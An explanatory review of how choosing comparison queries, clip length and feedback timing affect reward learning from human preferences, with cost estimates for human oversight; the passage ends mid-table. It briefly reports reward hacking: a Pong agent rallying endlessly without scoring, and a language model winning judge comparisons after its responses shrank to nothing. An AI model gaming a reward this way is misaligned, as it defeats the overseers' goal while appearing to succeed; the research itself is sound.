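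Every version used the same number of comparisons, so the ablation doesn't show how many disagreement selection saved. To measure that, the team would have had to train agents with different numbers of random comparisons and find how many were needed to match the full system's score with 700. A higher score with the same number of comparisons might correspond to a saving of ten comparisons or several hundred.

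### What removing the ensemble changed

The version without an ensemble neither chose questions by disagreement nor averaged the predicted rewards. If it did worse than the full system, either change could be the cause.

The random-queries version kept all three models and their averaged reward, so it differed from the full system only in how it chose pairs. The no-ensemble version also chose pairs at random but used only one model, so comparing it with the random-queries version shows the effect of having three models.

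Suppose the full system scored 90 on some task, random queries 85 and no ensemble 70. Choosing the questions would account for 5 points and the ensemble for 15. Someone who compared only the full system with the single model would credit disagreement selection with 20 points, four times its actual contribution. (These scores are invented.)

Even the second comparison may not isolate the effect of averaging. The team trained each model in the ensemble on only part of the human comparisons and used the rest to check the fit. The paper doesn't say whether the single model had more data. If it did, the extra data could have partly made up for the lack of averaging.

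Christiano and colleagues list the ensemble, but not selection by disagreement, among the modifications that early experiments had found helpful. Clarke later included the same control, agents with several reward models and random questions, to make sure that any gain from choosing questions did not simply come from the ensemble. The ensemble made no significant difference on CartPole. On a small grid world, the ensemble with random questions seemed to do worse than a single model, although Clarke ran each version only three times.

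### Why chosen questions might do harm

The 2017 team called its rule crude, which suggests that a better measure of uncertainty would solve the problem. Rahtz raised another possibility, that choosing the clips with the most uncertain predictions may use too many questions on strange behaviour and too few on common situations. The reward model would then be less accurate in the situations the agent encounters most than in those it rarely encounters. Random selection avoids this bias because common situations come up often in a random sample.

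Clarke tested seven explanations for the mixed results, using a simulated rater and a DQN agent. Several concerned the measure of uncertainty. On CartPole, Clarke tried four measures, including the crude one from 2017 and more refined ones such as information gain, and two ways of obtaining the uncertainty. Over 20 runs, none did significantly better than random questions.

Another explanation was that the system chose too many questions at once. When Clarke chose questions by information gain, agents needed fewer comparisons if the reward model was updated after each answer than if it was updated after every ten. This supports the worry that questions that are useful individually can be repetitive as a batch. The size of the 2017 system's batches after the opening ones is unknown, so it is hard to say how much this affected the results.

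Clarke also found that fitting the reward model from scratch after every batch worked better than continuing to train the old one. This helped random selection too, so it doesn't explain why chosen questions had no advantage.

The most useful explanation was that CartPole needed only about 30 comparisons in some of the experiments, and with so few answers the models' uncertainty is unreliable. To make the choice of questions matter more, Clarke built a grid of 16 cells with a goal and a cell of lava. About 95 percent of the clips from a randomly moving agent contained neither, and only 1 percent reached the goal. Random selection wasted most of its questions on uneventful clips. Both the 2017 measure and information gain did better, in three runs each.

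Clarke concluded that choosing questions helps when the reward takes more than a few dozen answers to learn and informative clips are uncommon but not so rare that they never become candidates. This could explain why the 2017 results differed between tasks. The upright pole may have been too easy for selection to matter, and Enduro too hard. But Clarke used a small grid, which is very different from Atari, and did not repeat the experiments on the 2017 games or the more complex robots.

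### When all the questions came at the start

The 2017 team wrote much more about the version that asked all its questions at the beginning. On Pong, this agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. An endless rally earns no points, whereas the full system won by about 20.

This happened because the reward model had learned only part of the goal. Its training clips came from an untrained agent, which in Pong mostly misses the ball, so they showed many lost points and probably few won ones. Once the agent had learned to return the ball, it faced situations that the comparisons did not cover, and people gave no new answers to correct the model.

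Leike and colleagues describe a similar failure when people stopped giving feedback early in training. The reward model can predict too high a reward in unfamiliar situations, which encourages the agent to seek out those situations. In their example, the agent came to prefer hitting the ball back and forth over winning or losing a point. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

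The Atari agents in this test had 500 fewer comparisons than the others, but that is unlikely to explain the failure, because the full system played Pong well with only 3,300. There were enough answers, but most were about the wrong stage of training.

Asking all the questions at the start also made selecting them by disagreement largely useless. The fairest comparison is therefore with random queries, which were chosen with equally little information but continued throughout training. Christiano and colleagues do not discuss that comparison, but they describe bizarre behaviour only in the agents trained without later questions.

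### How much of the agent's behaviour to show

On the robot tasks, the team also tried replacing each 1.5-second clip with a single time step. Performance changed a great deal, and the team judged that getting the same results would have taken significantly more comparisons. The team did not run this test on Atari because the reward model there needs several consecutive frames to produce a reward.

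The two versions used the same number of questions, but the one with clips covered far more behaviour. A robot clip contained 15 to 60 time steps, so 700 pairs of clips covered 21,000 to 84,000 steps, while 700 pairs of single steps covered 1,400. More behaviour per answer gives the reward model more situations to learn from, although each answer is still only a choice between two clips.

Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the second half of a clip often adds less information than the first. A longer clip also makes it harder to work out which moment decided the answer.

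Whether to count clips or frames depends on what is scarce. Simulated frames cost almost nothing, but a rater's time is expensive, and Christiano and colleagues saved little rater time by making clips shorter than one to two seconds.

An invented example shows why a middle clip length can be best. In it, a pair of clips takes 3 seconds to judge if each clip lasts 1.5 seconds or less, and 6 seconds if each lasts 3 seconds. Doubling the length makes an answer 1.4 times as useful, and an answer about 1.5-second clips has a value of 1.

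| Clip length | Value of an answer | Time to judge | Value per second of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 seconds | 0.71 | 3 seconds | 0.24 |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.00 | 3 seconds | 0.33 |
| 3 seconds | 1.40 | 6 seconds | 0.23 |

Lengthening a clip up to 1.5 seconds takes no more of the rater's time. Beyond that, doubling the length doubles the rating time but not the value of the answer. The best length is the point at which more footage starts to add rating time, and the team chose its clips roughly this way.

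The ablation probably understates the advantage of clips for real people. The simulated rater knew the exact reward for a single step, while a person looking at a still image of a robot might not know whether it was jumping or falling. The team found that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. Clips also reduce the number of ties in games where points are rare, since two single frames would nearly always both score zero.

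### Comparisons against numerical scores

In the last ablation, the simulated rater gave the total reward of each clip as a number, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though they only show which of two clips is better, not how good each one is.

Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the varying scale of the rewards. The model trained on scores minimised squared error. Predicting 90 for a clip worth 100 gives a squared error of 100, while predicting 1 for a clip worth 2 gives a squared error of only 1. Fitting therefore concentrates on clips with extreme totals, even when small differences matter more for learning the next step. A model trained on comparisons mainly has to put the clips in the right order.

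On Atari, this problem largely disappeared because the system limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so the model in effect only had to predict the reward's sign. The team reported that the two methods gave significantly different results on the games, but that neither was consistently better. Vitalab (2024), a university group that publishes summaries of papers, read the same graphs differently, as favouring comparisons almost everywhere except on Breakout.

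The test also favoured numerical scores, because the simulated rater's scores were always exact. The team had chosen comparisons mainly because people found them much easier to give consistently than scores, especially on the robot tasks and the new behaviours. On the robot tasks, the agent did worse with exact scores than with comparisons, even though an exact score contains more information than a choice between two clips. This result is awkward for any rule that chooses questions purely by how much information the answers contain.

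### When to ask, how much to show, and which pair to choose

The team's descriptions suggest that the timing of the questions and the length of the clips mattered more than the choice of pairs. The team reports that agents performed poorly when all the questions were asked early, as in Pong, and that there were large differences when people compared single frames instead of clips. Picking pairs at random sometimes worked better than the full system.

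The tests were not equally severe, however. Asking nothing after the start and showing only one time step are extreme settings, whereas random selection is a sensible default. A fair comparison for those extremes might be a rule that deliberately picks the least informative pairs, which could have failed just as badly. The team did not report milder versions of the other two tests, such as asking half of the questions at the start or using clips half as long. Lee and colleagues later found that lowering or raising the question rate over time seldom gave a big gain over a constant rate, which suggests that the exact schedule matters little as long as the questions continue.

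Timing also overlaps with selection, because continuing to ask questions helps by showing the rater new behaviour, which is already a way of choosing what to ask about. Random selection in 2017 drew its pairs from the agent's recent behaviour. When the Pong agent began to rally endlessly, a random sample would have been mostly rallies, and the rater could have preferred any clip in which the agent won a point. Disagreement selection could only improve the choice among those recent clips, which may be why its effect was so much harder to see.

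## Later comparisons of chosen and random questions, 2018 to 2026

In tests since 2017, the effect of choosing questions has ranged from no benefit to cutting the number needed by more than half. The teams worked on different tasks and estimated uncertainty in different ways, which probably explains much of the range.

### Games and simulated robots

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues abandoned the use of ensemble disagreement to choose clips. They wrote that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed the reward model's training. The sentence gives no scores or number of runs, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. The team still considered uncertainty the ideal basis for choosing clips, which suggests that they blamed the ensemble's estimates rather than the idea of choosing by uncertainty.

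In 2021, Lee and colleagues did find that choosing the questions helped on Quadruped, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. They used PEBBLE, a successor to the 2017 system. In PEBBLE, the robot first explores on its own for 10,000 steps, earning a reward for reaching positions unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show more varied movement than those of a robot acting at random. Like the 2018 Atari agents, PEBBLE learns from stored experience.

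A simulated rater answered 1,000 or 2,000 questions over ten sessions, and each selection rule was tested in ten runs. Choosing questions by disagreement led to better agents than choosing them at random. So did choosing the pairs with the highest entropy, which requires only one reward model. Lee and colleagues averaged the middle half of the runs, so one or two lucky runs can't explain the advantage.

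When the simulated rater could declare a tie, the agents trained on chosen questions did better than those trained on random ones, even though more of their questions ended in ties. Lee and colleagues expect uncertain pairs to give the reward model more information. Even a tie can help, because it corrects any model in the ensemble that strongly favoured one of the clips.

Lee and colleagues also tried picking clips that differed as much as possible from each other, but this took longer and worked no better than random selection. Rules that first kept the uncertain pairs and then chose a varied subset did worse than choosing by disagreement or entropy alone. Repetitive batches were therefore probably not a serious problem on this task, even with 100 or 200 questions per session.

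The benefit was smaller in a test on another robot. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained a simulated running robot on the answers of two simulated raters with different priorities. To choose questions, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept the most uncertain ones. Over five runs, the agents trained on chosen pairs stayed slightly ahead of those trained on random pairs.

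Changing the length of the clips made a bigger difference. With 300 questions to each rater, agents trained on single steps or 35-step clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, and agents trained on 50-step clips overtook them. Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each question matters significantly more than which clips are shown. The 2017 ablations suggested the same, but they compared clips only with single steps. The later test also included a moderately shorter clip, which is a less extreme comparison.

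### Better estimates of uncertainty

If selection worked poorly because of the ensemble's estimates, better estimates should improve it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, one of them an ensemble of five networks. The researchers used recorded behaviour from 12 tasks, including running robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. The learner could ask only 60 questions, and a simulated rater answered them with some randomness. The researchers ran each method 12 times on every task.

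When questions were chosen by information gain, which discounts randomness in the answers, all five methods predicted new answers at least as well as with random questions. With disagreement or entropy, at least one method did worse than with random questions.

The researchers' own method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a probability distribution over reward models. A full distribution over a network's weights would need a table with an entry for every pair of weights. The networks in this test had roughly 5,000 weights, so the table would have about 25 million entries. PreferenceEKF instead finds 200 directions in a first round of ordinary training and lets the weights vary only along those, which reduces the table to 40,000 entries.

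After each answer, the method updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements, without having to revisit earlier answers. It can then draw 100 plausible reward models with little computation and compare their predictions. On average across the tasks, it predicted new answers at least as well as the other methods, even when it drew only five models. None of the five methods predicted crowd workers' answers well, which the researchers attribute to differences between the workers' preferences.

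An estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong before the first question. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that first learns from demonstrations, using ten in their simulations. A person who shows the robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it away from a laptop but ignore how close it comes to other people. The robot may then be confident but wrong about how much that distance matters, and a standard selection rule has to use its first questions to correct the error.

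Merker and colleagues reset the estimates for such neglected features to complete uncertainty, so that the same rule immediately selects questions about them. In simulation, this did up to 30.8 percent better than standard selection when the robot could ask few questions. That figure compares two ways of choosing questions, so it doesn't measure a saving over random ones. The reward was a weighted sum of known features, which makes its uncertainty much easier to estimate than a neural network's. In a study with real users, the reset also led to more accurate rewards, especially when the robot told people which features to look at.

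### A saving of more than half, with simulated users

Park and Collins (2026) report a much larger saving in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. Their system is meant to adjust an assistive robot, such as a powered leg brace, to its user. The user tries each new setting for about two minutes and compares it with the previous one. The system has to learn both how the settings affect physical outcomes, such as the user's energy use, and how much the user values each outcome.

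In the main test, 30 simulated users cared about eight outcomes. Park and Collins counted the questions each rule needed before the system mispredicted only 10 percent of new comparisons:

| Rule | Questions needed | Saving over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 958 | – |
| Information gain | 563 | 41% |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 57% |

Information gain picks the setting whose comparison should reveal most about what the user values. Boundary lookahead, the team's own rule, starts with a set of other settings that the user might rank either above or below the current one. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible outcomes and answers, then calculates how the system would learn from them and how much uncertainty about those settings would remain. It selects the question that should leave the least uncertainty. This comes closer than the 2017 rule to measuring the true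 value of information, because it scores an answer by its use in other decisions.

Asking 413 questions instead of 958 would save about 18 hours of trials, but 413 would still take nearly 14 hours. Most of that time goes into telling apart settings that users like almost equally. When the test left out the closest pairs, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions.

The users were all simulated, and the exact figures call for caution. The team extrapolated results for the runs that never reached 10 percent error, and the simulated users' preferences came from the same family of smooth functions that the system assumed. The system remained accurate with three other families, but that result doesn't show whether it kept its advantage over random questions.

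Information gain saved questions when there were few outcomes, but at the highest number tested, it needed more questions than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that when there are many outcomes, the predictions of plausible reward models differ widely in regions with little data, and the rule keeps selecting questions about those regions. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage at every number of outcomes tested. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues had also seen random selection catch up with their rule as the number of dimensions rose.

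With more noise in the answers and measurements, every rule required more questions, but choosing the questions reduced the number needed by a larger proportion. This is plausible for rules that can distinguish noise from a lack of knowledge, since noisy answers create more pairs that are merely hard to judge. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, agents often performed poorly when the rater gave wrong answers, although all of those agents used disagreement selection.

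### Summaries and a pretrained language model

Choosing questions well should matter more for text than for video clips, because each comparison takes longer. Gleave and Irving assume that comparing two summaries takes five minutes, while the 2017 raters took three to five seconds per pair of clips.

Gleave and Irving trained reward models on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each started from a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. People had already answered 92,858 comparisons, but the learning algorithm could use only 4,096 of the answers. To choose each question, it drew 16 pairs of summaries at random and picked the pair that seemed most informative.

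The study compared three rules for choosing questions with random selection. One rule picked the pair whose answer the model predicted with the least certainty, and another picked the pair with the highest variance across an ensemble. The third, Thompson sampling, picked a member of the ensemble at random and chose the data point that member gave the highest reward. Over five runs, no rule led to significantly better predictions of new human choices than random selection did. The result was the same with 1,024 answers.

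With all 92,858 comparisons, a model of this size predicted about 62 percent of people's choices, and guessing would get 50 percent right. Any advantage therefore had to appear within a range of only about 12 percentage points.

To find out why selection hadn't helped, Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement within an ensemble shows where its predictions are wrong. They needed to know how likely people were to give each answer, which a single human answer doesn't reveal. So they trained one reward model on all the human answers and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on answers drawn from those probabilities and measured how far each predicted probability was from the first model's.

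The correlation between the ranking of pairs by disagreement and their ranking by error was about 0.25 with three models, the number in the 2017 system, and at most 0.36, with 42 models. It would be 1 if disagreement were a perfect guide to error. Measured in the usual way, by squaring the correlation, disagreement accounted for no more than 13 percent of the variation in error.

Disagreement is a poor guide to error, but it still gives some information. If both follow a bell curve, the pair with the largest error among 16 random pairs is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.36, the pair with the most disagreement has an error about 0.36 × 1.77 = 0.64 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.44 with a correlation of 0.25. Selection would still find pairs that the ensemble predicts worse than average. The weak correlation is therefore a reason to expect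 a small gain, which five runs may not have been enough to detect.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the models in the ensemble were too similar. All started from the same pretrained language model, with only the last layer set at random, so they probably shared many of their mistakes. Training them on different samples of the answers made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving's suggested remedies include pretraining several separate language models, which would take a lot of computation, and simulating ensembles of thousands of members.

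Human disagreement added to the difficulty, because people largely agree about some pairs of summaries and are split on others. The reward models were not generally overconfident, since their probabilities were fairly accurate overall, but they could not reliably tell pairs they had yet to learn about from pairs on which people disagree.

### Training language models on their own responses

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested choosing which responses to compare while language models were being trained. The team used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round, the language model wrote several responses to each prompt, the system chose pairs of them, and another AI model judged which response in each pair was better. The team trained four language models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters,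 three times for each setting.

The selection rule first kept the prompts for which the model's responses were most unpredictable. From these, it took the pairs of responses that differed most in implied reward, which the system calculates from how much more likely training has made each response. This second step does the opposite of what Zhao and Jun recommend, which is to ask about near-ties, and it doesn't measure disagreement between models. The experiment therefore shows more about this rule than about selection in general.

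Oh and colleagues tested three of the language models on prompts that check whether a model avoids harmful responses. Four AI judges compared each trained model's responses with those it gave before this training, and the score was how often the judge preferred the trained model's. Selecting pairs and choosing them at random each gave the higher average in six of the twelve combinations of model and judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs did better for all three models, in one case by 85 to 66 percent.

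Choosing pairs did seem to prevent some serious failures. In three of the twelve combinations, models trained on random pairs lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on tests of general ability, while those trained on chosen pairs lost less than one point. The random runs varied so much that a single run probably caused most of the loss in each of the three combinations. One run that lost nearly 30 points and two that lost little would produce such figures.

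Oh and colleagues say this benefit was clearest for one of the smaller models, Gemma-2B, and that the gaps were far smaller for the others. But in their results, Llama-3.2-3B lost about as much as Gemma-2B when the weakest judge provided the answers. These three combinations were also the only ones in which selection had a large advantage in the judges' preferences. In the other nine, it was never ahead by more than about one percentage point. The benefit probably comes from a few failed runs, so it could still be chance.

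Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models need little steering, and that their varied responses already make a good set of questions. That would explain why random pairs did so well, but the experiment did not include a model without pretraining for comparison.

Zhao and Jun report that their rules, which favour near-ties, needed fewer answers than existing methods on real and artificial preference data. This advantage appeared both in the reward model's accuracy and in its ability to pick the best of several responses. Their reward, like that of Merker and colleagues, is a weighted sum of fixed features, so the learner can calculate its uncertainty from the questions it has asked instead of relying on a few networks with the same origin.

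### Better predictions and better behaviour

A rule can improve the reward model without improving the agent that learns from it. The PreferenceEKF study also trained agents on the reward models that its five methods had learned from chosen questions. All five groups performed about equally well and matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward, so more accurate predictions could hardly have improved their behaviour.

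Park and Collins found a similar pattern in the settings their system finally recommended. After 1,000 questions, boundary lookahead and information gain led to about equally good settings when the robot could use its full range. Boundary lookahead did better when the team restricted that range in 210 different ways, as a change of hardware or a safety rule might. A more accurate reward model is evidently more useful when the system has to find a new solution without asking more questions.

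Lee et al. and Adikari et al. measured how well the robots performed according to the true reward, so the benefits they found were in the robots' behaviour. Gleave and Irving measured only how well the reward model predicted comparisons of existing summaries, so chosen questions might still have helped a language model that later learned from that reward model and produced unusual summaries.

The measure of behaviour can also be misleading. In one case described by Oh and colleagues, the average response of Gemma-2B shrank from about 206 characters to none during training, while its win rate according to the judge rose from 50 to more than 70 percent. Researchers who measured only the win rate could favour a selection rule that had ruined the model.

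### What selection costs in computing

Scoring candidate clips takes little computation for small reward models, as it did in 2017. Most of the computation goes into keeping several models up to date, which Ibarz and colleagues wanted to avoid. PreferenceEKF reduces this computation by updating one distribution after each answer. It trained about five times faster than the ensemble of five networks and more than 40 times faster than the slowest of the other methods.

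For language models, producing and scoring the candidates takes a lot of time. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, a round of choosing pairs and learning from them took 181 seconds on average with selection and 9 seconds without. Because AI judges gave the answers, selection could not save human time, and it brought no consistent improvement to justify the longer rounds.

The same overhead might be worthwhile with human raters. Suppose that each round yields only one answer, that a person needs five minutes to give it, and that selection halves the number of questions. Saving five minutes of human time would then take about three minutes of extra computing. If the person needed only four seconds, as for a pair of clips, the same computing would save four seconds. This calculation assumes that selection reduces the number of questions, but neither experiment on fine-tuned language models found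 that it did.

### When choosing the questions helps

The tests that included random questions differ in what they learned, where their uncertainty estimates came from, and what they compared:

| Study | Task | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Chosen questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari games | ensemble | no improvement |
| Lee and colleagues | four-legged robot | ensemble, or entropy of one model | better agents |
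| Gleave and Irving | text summaries | ensemble from one language model | no significant gain in accuracy |
| Adikari and colleagues | running robot, two raters | entropy | slightly better agents |
| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | 12 tasks with recorded behaviour | five methods | equal or better predictions with information gain, sometimes worse with other rules |
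| Park and Collins | simulated users of an assistive robot | models with calculated uncertainty | 41 to 57 percent fewer questions with eight outcomes |
| Oh and colleagues | responses of language models | unpredictability of the model's own responses | no consistent gain |

Choosing the questions can help only if some candidates are much more informative than others. Suppose a system can ask about 100 of 1,000 candidate pairs. If 5 percent of the candidates are informative, 100 randomly chosen pairs would include about 5 informative ones, while a perfect selection rule would find all 50. If 60 percent are informative, a random choice would already include about 60, and a perfect rule could raise this only to 100. The perfect rule would need about 60 questions to find as many informative pairs as 100 random questions, so selection could save at most about 40 percent of the questions.

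Choosing questions helped on Clarke's grid, which was close to the first case because about 95 percent of the clips showed nothing of interest. Pairs of fluent summaries are probably closer to the second. Gleave and Irving mention that the pairs in their data may all have been similarly informative, and that a system able to create new pairs might find better questions. PEBBLE's early exploration could make choosing questions less useful, because it makes random clips more informative, or more useful, because it gives a selection rule more kinds of behaviour to choose from.

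Even with a good set of candidates, the system has to recognise the informative ones. Selecting by entropy worked well enough on Quadruped. The usual simulated rater there made no mistakes, so an unpredictable answer nearly always meant that the model had something to learn. When people compare summaries, an unpredictable answer could equally mean that people disagree. Distinguishing these cases requires a realistic range of plausible reward models, which is harder to obtain when there are many dimensions or when all the models started from the same pretrained network.

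Pretraining makes selection less useful because it reduces the number of answers a model needs, which leaves fewer to save, and makes the members of an ensemble more alike. Gleave and Irving expect pretraining and selection to conflict, because a model has to stay close to its pretrained starting point to benefit from it. The reward models of 2017 did not have this problem, since they learned only from comparisons. In that respect, the robot tests are a better guide than the language-model tests to what disagreement selection could do for the backflip. But the rater in the robot tests was a program, and the largest gain for agents came from a single task.

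## What the numbers implied for the cost of human oversight

In several of the later tests, choosing the questions saved no comparisons. How much this matters depends on what a comparison costs, which in 2017 was less than a cent.

### Twenty-five dollars of computing, 36 of labour

In a footnote to the preprint of their paper, Christiano and colleagues worked out what an Atari run cost. They rented a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card for about $700 a month, and a run took about a day, so the computing cost about $25. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per comparison.

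Because the two costs were so close, they concluded that further reductions in the number of comparisons were already bringing diminishing returns. The arithmetic supports this for Atari. Someone earning the minimum wage would have cost about $6,700 to score all 930 hours of play in a run. The reward model cut that to $36, so later improvements could save at most another $36. Halving the number of comparisons would lower the total from $61 to $43, a saving of 30 percent, and eliminating them would still leave a cost of $25.

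The conference version of the paper omits both the footnote and the remark about diminishing returns. The team may have doubted the argument or simply needed the space.

The estimate covers a single successful run. It leaves out failed runs, the time raters spent learning the game, and the engineers' own work, which was probably the largest cost of all. (Rahtz's reproduction took eight months.)

### The same sum at other wages

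The minimum wage is a low estimate of what human judgment costs. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, lists what people earn for training AI models. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour, and the average AI trainer earns $31. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, pays $111 on average and advertises up to $250 for doctors.

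The table applies these rates to the five hours of rating in the 2017 estimate and leaves the computing at $25:

| Hourly pay | Labour for 5,000 comparisons | Saving on the total if half as many are enough |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 (minimum wage) | $36 | 30% |
| $12 to $25 (simple tasks) | $60 to $125 | 35% to 42% |
| $31 (average AI trainer) | $155 | 43% |
| $111 (Mercor average) | $555 | 48% |
| $250 (highest rate for doctors) | $1,250 | 49% |

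At $31 an hour, labour costs six times as much as computing, so the two costs are no longer comparable. A client that hires through an agency also pays more than the wage. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. At that rate, $36 in wages would cost the client $54.

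But judging Pong doesn't require a doctor, and even at Mercor's average rate, halving the comparisons would save less than $300 per run. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons cost $4 to $7 at the minimum wage. The 2017 conclusion therefore holds for these tasks at most plausible wages, in the sense that reducing the comparisons further would save little money.

Slower training can also make computing cost more than human labor again. In the 2018 runs with human raters, Ibarz and colleagues collected answers about every six hours, or roughly every 12 of the run's 500 training rounds. At that pace, a run takes about ten days. Renting a machine for that long would cost about $240 at the 2017 price, while 6,800 comparisons at 750 an hour would cost $66 at the minimum wage.

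### How much of the agent's experience people saw

The argument that human oversight had become practical also relied on how little of the agent's behaviour a person had to review. The published figure is 0.1% in the abstract in the conference's online data and "less than 1%" in the abstract of the conference paper itself.

Measured in agent steps, 5,500 comparisons covered 0.55% of an Atari run. Ibarz and colleagues counted the same way a year later. Their 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.68%, which they also described as less than 1%.

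The lower figure may come from counting frames of the game instead of the agent's steps. An Atari agent acts once every four frames, and the clips show 15 frames per second while the game runs at 60. A run of 50 million steps therefore contains 200 million frames, and a rater sees at most 275,000 of them, or 0.14%. This is a guess, but it also fits another number in the paper.

Christiano and colleagues write that a separate reward model reduces "interaction complexity" by roughly three orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1,000. They don't define the term, and the size of the reduction depends on what it compares:

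| Comparison | Whole run | Human part | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent steps taken and seen | 50 million | 275,000 | about 180 times |
| Hours of play and hours of rating | 930 | about 5 | about 185 times |
| Game frames produced and seen | 200 million | 275,000 | about 730 times |
| Agent steps taken and answers given | 50 million | 5,500 | about 9,100 times |

Counting frames gives the reduction closest to a factor of 1,000, so the team may have derived both this claim and the 0.1% that way. Hours matter more for the cost of oversight, and they fell by a factor of a little under 200, which is still a very large saving.

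Even "less than 1%" does not hold for every behaviour without a score. The agent that learned to keep level with other cars in Enduro used about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames. If its clips also had 25 steps, the rater could have seen up to 65,000 steps, 1.6% of the total. For the backflip, the share was about 1%. These runs were much shorter than the standard Atari runs, so each comparison covered a larger share of the experience.

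### Why others on the team wanted fewer comparisons

Leike and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same experiments. They wrote that people might have to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before the method could be used on real-world problems. OpenAI also said it would keep working to reduce the amount of feedback needed.

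The two views are compatible if a comparison in the real world takes more human time than one in Atari. The adjustable leg brace that Park and Collins studied needs about two minutes of trial per comparison, so 5,000 comparisons would take about 167 hours instead of five. The wearer also can't hand the work to contractors, since only the wearer knows how each setting feels.

Leike and colleagues suggested letting people give feedback in ordinary language, which could convey more than a choice between two clips. Ibarz and colleagues also called comparisons inefficient, because a person can provide only "a few hundred bits per hour" that way.

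That estimate fits their own figures. At 750 comparisons an hour, two-way answers could carry at most 750 bits an hour. The error rates they observed, 5 to 10 percent, reduce that maximum to between about 400 and 540 bits if the mistakes are random. Someone demonstrating an Atari game chooses among 18 actions 15 times a second, which gives an upper limit of about 225,000 bits an hour. The true figure is far lower because most actions are easy to predict from the ones before. Many of those bits are also unrelated to the goal.

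### What demonstrations saved

Ibarz and colleagues found that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. An expert game tester recorded 12 to 84 minutes of play for each of the nine games, about 37 minutes on average. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings and then improved through comparisons.

The system also used the recordings to create comparisons without asking anyone. It paired each clip from the agent's early play with a random clip from a demonstration and assumed the demonstration was better. With the full schedule, this turned the first 500 questions into 1,500 comparisons.

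With demonstrations, these automatic comparisons and 3,400 answers, the worst result in any game was better than the median result across games with 6,800 answers alone. Ibarz and colleagues measured each result on a scale from random play to the best score in any of their experiments. A person would need about nine hours to give 6,800 answers, and a little over five to give 3,400 answers and an average demonstration.

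The reduction was larger on Q\*bert. With demonstrations, agents trained on 1,133 comparisons outperformed agents trained on 6,800 without them. Human time fell from nine hours to about three, including 84 minutes of demonstration. A simulated rater gave the answers in these tests, so the hours are estimates of how long people would have needed.

A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them. The expert could therefore have stopped playing earlier, so the true saving could be somewhat larger than the totals suggest.

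However, only four of the nine games benefited greatly from demonstrations, and the 2017 team had used only one of those four, Q\*bert. In most of the others, demonstrations made no significant difference. In Enduro they hurt performance, because the expert played worse than the agents that learned from comparisons. In Breakout the automatic comparisons hurt performance, because the expert never sent the ball behind the wall and the system treated the expert's play as the better example. "Typically halves" is therefore a fair summary of these nine games, three of which Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are hard to explore, but it may be too optimistic for the 2017 tasks.

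Demonstrations also cost more per hour if they require an expert, and they can't replace comparisons for tasks that people can't perform, such as the Hopper's backflip.

Ibarz and colleagues had less success with other ways to reduce the number of comparisons. Starting the reward model from parts of a network trained to recognise objects in small pictures helped slightly on a few games. A technique for learning from the agent's unrated frames helped little and made training less stable.

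### From seconds to minutes per judgment

Pretraining became much more useful when researchers applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with a 774-million-parameter language model already trained to predict web text. They asked people to choose the best of four texts instead of the better of two, because a rater who has read the opening passage can judge several continuations without rereading it. A choice among four texts can carry up to two bits of information.

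Training the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style took 5,000 human choices. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for the cheerful style and 86 percent for the descriptive one. Using 10,000 or 20,000 choices gave similar results. The language model was much larger than an Atari agent's network, but it learned a goal expressed in language from about as many answers, presumably because it could already tell cheerful text from gloomy text.

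Summarising was harder, and Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 human choices each for Reddit posts and news articles. They planned to collect later data in batches instead of continuously, partly because quality control had been difficult while the model was training. They also expected the total amount of data to stay low because "human data is expensive".

In a follow-up project on summaries, people came to prefer the model's summaries to human-written ones after somewhat fewer than 100,000 comparisons. Gleave and Irving calculated that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. The table puts this next to the earlier tasks, with all labour at $31 an hour:

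| Task | Comparisons | Time for each | Total time | Labour at $31 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper backflip | 900 | under 4 seconds | under 1 hour | under $31 |
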